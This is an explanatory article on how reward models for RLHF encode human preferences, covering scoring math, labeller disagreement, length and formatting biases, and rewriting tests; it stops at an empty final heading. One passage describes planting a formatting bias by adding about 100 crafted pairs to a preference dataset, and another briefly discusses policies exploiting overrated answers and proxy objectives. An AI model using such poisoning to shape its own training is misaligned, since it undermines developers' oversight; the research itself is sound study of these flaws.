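# Interpretability of reward models and how precisely they encode human preferences

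## What a reward model is and what it should encode

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, which should be higher for answers people like better. Some papers call it a preference model. Developers train it on human comparisons. A person picks the one they prefer of two answers to the same prompt, and the network learns to give that answer the higher score. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Nobody reads most of these answers, so the policy learns from whatever the scores depend on.

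*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the best-known early recipe, which produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the outputs of language models. Their rankings on 33,000 prompts were used to train a reward model, and the policy was then trained against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. Recipes have since gained many more stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as the clearest public example. Most of its reinforcement learning uses problems with checkable answers, and reward models are used in the last stage for general preferences, which a program cannot easily check.

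Reward models are hard to audit because whatever preferences they encode are stored in billions of learned weights, rather than in explicit rules that add points for honesty or subtract them for rambling.

### From language model to reward model

Developers start from a pretrained language model, because judging text takes a good deal of knowledge about text. Such a model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its own output to them. The running vector is called the residual stream. In an ordinary language model, a last matrix turns the final vector into some 50,000 numbers, one for each token that might come next. To make a reward model, as Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, one swaps this matrix for another with a single output.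 The score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is then

$$r(x,y) = w_r \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state at the last token, $w_r$ is the weight vector of the new layer (the reward head) and $b$ is a constant. The network computes an output at every token, but the standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, throws away all of them except the last. The whole judgment takes one forward pass. A language model prompted to act as a judge writes out an explanation first; a reward model of this kind leaves nothing to read except the number.

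So anything that affects the score must be reflected in $h$ by the last token, and much of interpretability research is about what vectors like this one represent. Researchers usually describe them in terms of features, which are properties of the text that the network represents internally, such as being in French or containing an apology. They mostly take a feature to be a direction in activation space, where a vector that lies further along the direction has more of the property. This works often enough to be useful, though nobody has shown that it holds for everything a network computes. Riggs and Brinkmann suspect that a reward model gets most of its features from pretraining and mainly learns how to weigh them, but they call this an unsubstantiated hypothesis.

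A linear probe tests for a feature that the researcher has already thought of. One collects activations on, say, polite and rude answers, fits a linear classifier to tell them apart, and tries it on new answers. Success means that the information is there in a form a linear layer could read. It does not mean that the network makes any use of it. (The reward head is itself rather like a probe, one for "people would choose this", except that training adjusts the network underneath it at the same time.)

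A sparse autoencoder needs no such guess in advance. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *SAFER* (2025), which applies the method to a reward model, defines the dictionary as a set of $M$ directions in a space of dimension $d$, with $M$ much larger than $d$. Riggs and Brinkmann learned 32,000 directions for each layer they studied, in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, and considered 20 to 100 active directions at a time a good range. People or other language models then read the texts on which a direction is active and name the direction, but the name is an interpretation and can be wrong. Because the reward head is linear, any way of splitting $h$ into a sum at the final layer also splits the score into a sum.

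### Scores as predicted choices

The training data are preference pairs, with one answer marked chosen and the other rejected. To get from such marks to numbers, almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which predates language models and serves for any contest between pairs. It gives every item a positive strength and supposes that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, the probability that a person chooses answer $a$ over answer $b$ becomes

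$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores predict that people choose each answer half the time. A gap of 0.4 predicts that they choose the higher-scoring answer 60% of the time, a gap of 1 predicts 73%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the pairs. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. If 73% of labellers choose $a$ over $b$, the loss is lowest when $a$ scores almost exactly 1 point higher than $b$, because the predicted share then equals the real one.

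The score therefore reflects how reliably people choose one answer over another, not how much better it is. A tiny flaw that everyone notices can produce a wider gap in scores than a serious one that half of the labellers miss. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example. Answers of type A are always worth 1 to the evaluator. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates them at 0. Comparisons will favour A 60% of the time, so a well-fitted reward model scores A 0.4 higher, although B is better even by the evaluator's own ratings, which average 4 for B and 1 for A.

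Only differences in score between answers to the same prompt have meaning. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt, and a different constant for the next, changes no predicted choice, because the loss never compares answers across prompts. A score of −7 is therefore neither good nor bad by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point by hand, and shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. In practice, the same network scores every prompt, so its offsets are unlikely to be random, but the data don't determine them.

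One can check whether a gap of 1 really corresponds to 73% by plotting accuracy against the score gap, as Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the formula very closely, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrated the probabilities of publicly available reward models before using them, because such models may be overconfident. It is safest to treat the percentages as what training aims for, and to test them on a particular model before relying on them.

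### The policy that a reward implies

If the policy simply maximised the score, it would soon leave the kind of text on which anyone had trained the reward model. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. For each prompt the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the KL divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_0(y\mid x)$. Here $\beta$ is the price of moving: a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its start.

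This problem has an exact solution. Define $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

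The ideal policy is the old policy with every answer reweighted by its score. Only score gaps matter here too, and a small $\beta$ magnifies them. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds between two answers by about 55.

One can also run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of every comparison. The remaining term, $\beta$ times the log ratio, is the implicit reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) substituted this reward for the score in the Bradley-Terry loss, which let them train the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They also proved that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy.

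*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to any two language models. Under mild conditions, the pair defines an implicit reward for which the second model would be the optimally trained version of the first, even if neither was trained on that reward. For a policy that was trained on a reward model, the implicit reward equals the reward model's score (up to a constant for each prompt) only if training reached the optimum, which real runs only approximate.

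The meaning of $\beta$ varies between papers. Christian and colleagues write the optimal policy with $\exp(\beta r)$ and weight the KL term by $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model. Under that convention, the log ratio in the implicit reward should be multiplied by $1/\beta$, but their formula multiplies it by $\beta$. For a fixed $\beta$, this error changes the scale of the rewards but not the order of the answers.

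### Where precision can be lost

Things can go wrong at three points between what people want and what a trained policy does. Casper and colleagues similarly divide the problems of RLHF into those of human feedback, the reward model and the policy.

The labels may differ from the intended preferences, meaning what people would want from an answer on reflection. Some of the difference comes from noise and inattention, and some from how the labels are collected. The labellers for InstructGPT had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labellers may have misread what the prompt writers meant. The instructions also changed during the project. The team asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first for the training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation, since that was what the team really cared about. A reward model that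 fitted the training labels perfectly would therefore have encoded an order of priorities that its makers did not hold.

The reward model may then differ from the labels. Many functions fit the same comparisons but score other responses differently, and Casper and colleagues stress that this can happen even when every label is correct. Pretraining helps determine which of these functions the network learns. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's language model Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom".

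Finally, the policy's behaviour may differ from what the reward model favours. Training can stop short of the optimum, or the policy can learn a rule that earned high scores in training but would not in a new situation. This differs from the better-known problem of the policy finding answers that the reward model overrates. In that case, the policy does what the scores favour, and the error was already in the reward model before optimisation made it matter more.

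*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines terms for such gaps. The base objective is whatever a training process selects for. Sometimes the trained network is itself an optimizer, meaning it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well on an objective represented inside it. That internal objective is the mesa-objective. The network is approximately aligned if the two objectives are approximately the same function, and the remaining error arises because the network has to represent the objective internally instead of receiving it directly from a programmer.

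Strictly, this definition does not cover reward models, because a reward model need not search for anything; it scores the answer it is given. Hubinger and colleagues say that a trained network may have no mesa-objective. But the two functions can still be compared without a search. The base objective of a reward model is agreement with the labels, and one scoring function (up to a constant for each prompt) would match the labellers' choices best. The learned score can be judged by how closely it approximates that function. The reward model also becomes part of an optimizer when someone uses it to pick the best of many sampled answers. Hubinger and colleagues discuss designs like this, in which programmers supply the search and only the objective is learned. For the policy, high reward is the base objective, and the original definition applies if the policy turns out to be an optimizer.

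The same paper distinguishes approximate alignment, where a system pursues the base objective with some small error, from proxy alignment, where it pursues something that was only correlated with that objective in training. One example of proxy alignment is a cleaning robot that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner, which works until the robot finds it can also vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. A reward model that gave points for length, because longer answers happened to be better in its training data, would be closer to proxy alignment than to approximate alignment. It could still be as accurate as an approximately aligned model on answers like those in its training data.

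### Three meanings of "precisely encoded"

Claims that a reward model captures human preferences well can mean different things. Most often, they mean that the model predicts held-out labels, which is measured by how often it gives the chosen answer the higher score in pairs it has not seen. This accuracy is easy to measure but depends heavily on the pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used new prompts collected from people instead of reusing those of older tests, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Disagreement between labellers also limits how high accuracy can go. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

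A stricter meaning is that the score depends on the properties people care about for their own sake, and not on length, formatting or a confident tone. Ordinary accuracy cannot establish this when the two kinds of properties occur together, so a test has to vary them separately. The benchmark RM-Bench does this by inserting errors into answers and by restyling weaker answers to look more polished. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) says that a reward model does well on RM-Bench only if it rewards substance over style.

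In the most demanding sense, a reward model encodes human preferences precisely only if its scores stay accurate on unfamiliar answers. As the policy changes during training, its answers drift away from those that labellers compared, so a reward model that was accurate at the start of a run may not be by the end.

Bai and colleagues saw all of this in a single family of reward models. The scores predicted their crowdworkers' choices well and were well calibrated, as described above. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the largest model got 86% of the comparisons right but a few badly wrong. In the worst case, it scored a fluent account of the American presidential election with the wrong number of electors far above a plain admission of not knowing. The model may have rewarded polish over truth, but unfamiliarity may be the better explanation, because Anthropic staff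 had written the fluent answer by hand and the model had trained only on text from language models. The example alone cannot settle which explanation is right. Bai and colleagues also trained separate reward models on two halves of the data and optimised a policy against one of them. The two models' scores agreed early on but later diverged, with the model that was not used to train the policy giving the lower scores.

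The evidence has shifted on how well a reward model's success on preference labels predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues report that scores on their harder successor to RewardBench correlate strongly with performance in later use. Better test pairs seem to have fixed much of the mismatch, but a correlation across models doesn't show which properties any one model rewards.

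## What the human labels reward

Researchers can study the gap between intended preferences and labels by analyzing what the labelers' choices depend on, even before training a network.

### Agreement and the accuracy ceiling

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. For two public datasets, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 (MultiPref) and 0.389 (HelpSteer2), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which trained in-house annotators and outside annotators judged the same 209 pairs and could call a tie. The two groups gave the same verdict 70% of the time and opposite verdicts only 4.5% of the time. In the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. Many datasets force a choice, which would turn some of those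 near-ties into noisy labels.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample was small, but the researchers found weak preferences ("slightly better") unreliable enough to drop from their tests. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that annotators in two datasets often gave quite different scores on similar prompts, though similar prompts may sometimes deserve different scores.

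From a rate of agreement, one can estimate the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. Suppose that every pair has a majority view, and that each labeller independently gives it with the same probability $p$. Two labellers agree when both give the majority view or both give the minority view, so their rate of agreement is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

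For $a = 0.73$, $p$ is about 0.84. A model that always predicted the majority view would match about 84% of individual labels, and no model could do better without information about the labeller.

Some pairs are harder to judge than others, which lowers the ceiling on accuracy. If labellers always agreed on 46% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, they would still agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but the best possible accuracy would also be 73%. More generally, let $p$ be the probability that a labeller picks the majority's choice on a given pair, and let $q = 2p-1$. Agreement is then $(1+\overline{q^2})/2$ and the ceiling is $(1+\overline{q})/2$, where the bars are averages over pairs. Since $q$ lies between 0 and 1, its average must lie between $\overline{q^2} = 0.46$ and $\sqrt{0.46} \approx 0.68$. This puts the ceiling between 73%, as in the example, and 84%, when all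 pairs are equally hard. A reward model that gets 73% of single labels right might therefore be at the ceiling or as much as 11 percentage points below it.

The equal-$p$ assumption also hides who disagrees. An even split can mean that everyone is unsure, or that two groups are certain but disagree, and one score per answer cannot represent the second case. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for such differences in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people from many countries rated answers from 21 language models. People differed in stable ways, especially in how much they cared about length. But most had held only about six conversations, too few to estimate their tastes well, and personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

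### Extracting preferences from the choices

Researchers can find out what labellers reward by describing each answer with a list of properties and fitting a regression that predicts the labeller's choice from the differences between answers. If they write the list themselves, they will miss any property they did not think of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to generate the list from the text of the answers, without a reward model.

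The researchers turned each answer into a vector with a general-purpose embedding model and subtracted one answer's vector from the other's. The autoencoder learned to rebuild these differences from a dictionary of only 32 directions, with about four active for each pair. Larger dictionaries mostly added near-duplicates, presumably because two answers to one prompt differ in only a few ways. A language model read five pairs on which a direction was strongly active and described how the answers differed. A second model applied that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept it only if the results correlated significantly with the direction's activity. On average, about 20 of the 32 descriptions passed. The mean correlation was 0.33, so the descriptions are only approximate.

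For each feature $j$ that passed, they fitted

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $z_j$ measures how much more of the feature answer $A$ has than answer $B$, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta_j$ thus describes choices between answers of equal length. Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. The results therefore don't show how well labellers reward correctness on such questions.

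Labellers consistently favoured direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, as these examples show.

| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by visitors to a public website) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
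| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment (paid annotators) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit (upvotes on comments) | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

Some of these preferences conflict. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena, but PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other property. These conflicts don't necessarily mean that the groups hold different values, because the people, prompts and answers all differ between datasets. PRISM's organisers, for example, encouraged participants to talk about subjects like abortion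 and religion, where few people want jokes. But developers commonly mix such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture must either average the conflicting preferences or learn which preference applies to which prompts.

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) derives 21 categories of preference, which covered more than 90% of choices in a test with 50 people. This is compatible with the previous result, despite the apparent contradiction. People may draw on a short list of reasons everywhere but weigh them differently, or even in opposite directions, from one setting to another.

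Movva and colleagues used AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, to measure how well the features predict the choices. Averaged over five datasets, the features reached 0.672 and a reward model trained on the same data reached 0.766. The features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on average, ranging from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. The low share on HH-RLHF may reflect the method more than the labels. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used 23 hand-picked features, rated by GPT-4, and came within a point of a large reward model's accuracy on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. One difference is that the autoencoder in Movva and colleagues' study was given only the answers. Adding information about how the answers relate to the prompt improved predictions on HH-RLHF.

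These are all correlations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, but they also tested one preference by changing the labels. On LMArena, the refusals that voters disliked were often correct refusals of toxic requests. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores barely changed. So the reward model had learned this preference from the labels, and a fairly small number of pairs accounted for much of the effect.

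Choices can also differ from what labellers say they want. PRISM's participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity before they saw any answers. Chen and colleagues found that length, formatting and refusal language, which were not in the survey, predicted participants' ratings of the answers at least as well as text measures of the surveyed qualities. The text measures may be poor, so this does not prove that people misjudge their own tastes. When Chen and colleagues instead measured a quality by how other participants perceived each language model, people who said they valued it did favour the models that were strong on it.

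### Length

The best-studied preference in the labels is for longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the rule "pick the longer answer" on three datasets. It was right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack Exchange and 63.1% on RLCD. Only WebGPT has labels from hired annotators, since Stack Exchange uses upvotes and RLCD's labels are synthetic. A reward model trained on the WebGPT labels was right only 61.5% of the time, so the length rule alone achieved about half of the model's gain over the 50% expected from guessing.

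The bias toward longer answers varies a great deal in size. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. The bias looks more worrying in medicine, where *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that preferred clinical answers were systematically longer, and that preference was associated with lower scores on the criteria most important for safety.

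Some of the preference for length is surely reasonable, because longer answers tend to contain more. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits the quality a judge perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things like consistency and toxicity and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The study is about language models as judges, but the distinction applies to people too. People also differ in how much they want length. In PRISM, participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings.

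In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from that of quality. Practising lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so those choices could not be used to separate the two effects. The researchers therefore regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. Preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

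Suppose quality adds $Q$ points to the excellent document's win rate, and length adds $L$ points when it favours that document and subtracts $L$ when it doesn't. Then $50 + Q + L = 70.3$ and $50 + Q - L = 43.7$, so $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage was associated with length. But the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, and Yang and colleagues say the experiment cannot separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance. In the original comparisons, a bigger gap in length also did not make lawyers more likely to choose the longer document, which suggests they weren't judging by length alone.

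### Artefacts of how a dataset was made

Labels also reflect who wrote the answers and who judged them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured what small reward models memorise from PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained the same model on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, so that each pair was included in 20 subsets and held out of 5. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability the models give to the correct choice after training on the pair, minus the average when it was held out. A high score means the models could learn the label but could not infer it from the other pairs. They then looked for properties of the pairs that predicted these scores.

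In PRISM, the strongest predictor after the size of the participant's preference was which language models had written the two answers. The reward models had learned to favour the style of certain language models, and had to memorise the cases where a person preferred an answer from a usually unpopular model. Favouring those styles is partly sensible, since people tended to like the same models, but it helps little when a new policy writes the answers. The reward models could not learn this preference from Community Alignment, where a single language model wrote all the candidates.

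In Community Alignment, the reward models did badly on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the group's English or topics, and conclude that the models memorised a trait of the group through its prompts and choices. Education and recruitment wave almost coincide, so it is hard to say which one matters.

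The reward models also relied on length and compliance when they scored unseen pairs. They had to memorise pairs in which the shorter answer or the refusal won. These results are all associations, and each pair's held-out average comes from only five models.

### Which property will the network use?

Label statistics can show that a property correlates with being chosen, but not which of several correlated properties a network will learn to score. Suppose the reward has the form $a \cdot \text{length} + b \cdot \text{information}$, and in every training pair the responses' difference in length equals their difference in information. Then only the sum $a+b$ affects the fit. A network with all its weight on information predicts the same choices on such pairs as one with all its weight on length, but the two score an answer padded with empty sentences differently. *Reward Bias Substitution*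 (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference data can therefore fail to distinguish a relevant feature from a spurious one, which predicts the labels but which people don't want for its own sake.

Real datasets contain exceptions that should discourage a crude rule, but a network can memorise them and keep the rule for everything else, as Verhoeven and colleagues found for length. Balancing the data may not be enough either. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from RLCD until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, but the scores of a reward model trained on the remaining pairs still correlated strongly with length.

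The penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment poses the same problem. Three-quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompt. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise either irrelevant material or sustainability itself, and the difference would only appear when a user asked about sustainability.

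## Tests that change one property of an answer

An experimenter can find out which of several correlated properties affect a reward model's score by changing one property of an answer and nothing else, scoring both versions, and averaging the difference over many prompts. This requires only the ability to run the model, not access to its internals.

Write $y(1)$ for a version of an answer that has the property, and $y(0)$ for a version that lacks it but is otherwise identical. The effect of the property on the score is

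$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y(1)) - r(x,y(0))\big].$$

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* why the difference in average score between existing answers with a property and those without it is a misleading measure of that property's effect. Computing this difference would take less work than changing the property in each answer, but other properties can affect the result. If the negative answers in a dataset also have more typos, the difference measures sentiment and typos together, and scores can seem to depend on sentiment even when the reward model ignores it.

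### Rewriting twice

Researchers have no supply of pairs of answers that differ in exactly one property, so they use a language model to make them, with an instruction such as "make this longer, but change nothing else". The model usually changes other properties too. GPT-4o, for instance, corrects nearly every typo it finds, whatever the instruction.

Reber and colleagues used this tendency to build a test with a known answer, since starting a review with a vowel should not affect its score. They misspelled words only in film reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change how each review started. One misspelled review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when GPT-4o made it start with a consonant, because GPT-4o also removed the typos. The score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again.

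This suggests a remedy, which is to ignore the original and compare the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite. Suppose the score has the form $f(w,z)+g(e)$, where $w$ is 1 or 0 depending on whether the answer has the property, $z$ is everything the rewriter leaves alone, and $e$ is whatever it alters by accident. Start from an answer with $w=1$. The first rewrite has $w=0$ and accidents $e'$, and the second has $w=1$ again and accidents $e''$. The expected difference between them is

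$$f(1,z)+\mathbb{E}[g(e'')]-f(0,z)-\mathbb{E}[g(e')] = f(1,z)-f(0,z).$$

Comparing the original with the first rewrite would leave an extra term, $g(e)-\mathbb{E}[g(e')]$, which in the example is the two points for typos. In the full experiment, the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero as the share of misspelled words rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The derivation assumes that accidents are equally likely in both directions, and that they add to the score without interacting with anything else. Accidents that depend on the direction don't cancel out. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o, asked to make an answer more negative, changed a list of what a criminal justice degree "is able to" do into a list of what it is "unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. The method counts this as a large effect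 of positive sentiment, although the edit also reversed a factual claim.

The property being tested is whatever the rewriter changes when it follows the instruction. "Longer" can mean more facts or more padding, and a reward model could reasonably score these differently. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable, and advise reading the rewrites and adjusting the instruction. For several leading reward models of the time, they found much larger effects of length with simple subtraction than with double rewriting. They suggest that the well-known length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method, since scores may rise with length largely because longer answers tend to be better in other ways. The result covers film reviews and answers from a Reddit forum, lengthened or shortened by GPT-4o, so it doesn't show that every reward model is free of length bias.

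### Reward models and people on the same pairs

A property's effect on the score is not necessarily an error, since people may also prefer the longer version, for example. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore gave the same pairs to reward models and to people to measure directly how their preferences differed. They tested length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). GPT-4o wrote 100 pairs for each property by double rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The four reward models were all trained on the same public set of preference pairs, assembled by the developer Skywork.

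The reward models gave the longer version the higher score in 60.1% of pairs, but people chose it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Structure was the exception, as the reward models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time and people did so about as often. Across all five properties, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

That last figure needs some care, because the judges also disagreed with one another. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9% for length, counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3. That means the judges were unanimous on about 16% of pairs, whereas three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, though the judges could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. The majority's choice on any single length pair was therefore close to random, and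 no reward model could have matched it reliably. The averages are more reliable, because a gap of 26 points over about 100 pairs is too wide to be a sampling accident. For vagueness, the judges agreed much more and the mismatch was still above 50%, but these judges were the paper's own authors, who knew what they were testing.

The reward models slightly disfavoured jargon, but the new judges disfavoured it far more strongly. In a sample of training pairs where only one answer contained jargon, the labels favoured that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models were thus closer to their labels than to the new judges, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of people and their settings, rather than from the models mislearning their labels. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, so a labeller may have chosen an answer for its expertise and not for its jargon,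 while the new judges compared answers that differed only in jargon.

A fairly small amount of fine-tuning can shift these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per property, mostly pairs in which the unwanted property had been added to the rejected answer. The average gap between the reward models' rates and the human rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench barely moved, so a standard accuracy test can miss a large change in how much a model's scores depend on style.

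### Formatting, and how little data it takes

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) instead started with answers that already contained bold type, lists, emojis and similar patterns, and removed the pattern. Removing bold type doesn't change any words, so at least some of these pairs should isolate the pattern better than rewrites by a language model. They scored 200 pairs for each pattern.

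The reward model in the vowel experiment above, FsfairX, was among those they tested. Its training data are public, so one can compare its choices with what the labels favoured:

| Pattern | Share of preferred answers with it | Share of rejected answers with it | How often FsfairX scores the version with it higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
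| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The reward model's choices favor the same side as the labels on all six patterns, and the order of the patterns is nearly the same. But its choices are much more one-sided than the labels, which favor that side only slightly.

Some of this is due to the measure. A reward model's scores have no noise, so if bold type added 0.01 to every answer's score, the bold version would win every time. Average differences in score are more informative. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports them for a newer reward model, Skywork-V2-8B. On a broad mixture of prompts, bold type raised scores by 0.39 on average, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 60 to 40 for the bold version. Emojis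 lowered scores by 2.20. Lists made almost no difference on the broad mixture (0.02) but added 2.30 when users asked for how-to guides, where they often want a list.

Zhang and colleagues also planted biases. They started from a preference dataset of 71,600 pairs, deleted every pair that contained a pattern such as lists or bold type, and added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the pattern and the rejected one was the same answer without it. A reward model trained on the cleaned data favoured lists 51.0% of the time. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data, or about 100 pairs at most, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88.0%.

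This is alarming for anyone who hopes to clean a dataset by hand. It is also close to a best case for the attacker, because the cleaned data contained no other evidence about lists to counteract the new pairs. A hundred such pairs would presumably have less effect in a dataset that already had thousands of lists among both the preferred and the rejected answers.

### Scoring every one-word answer

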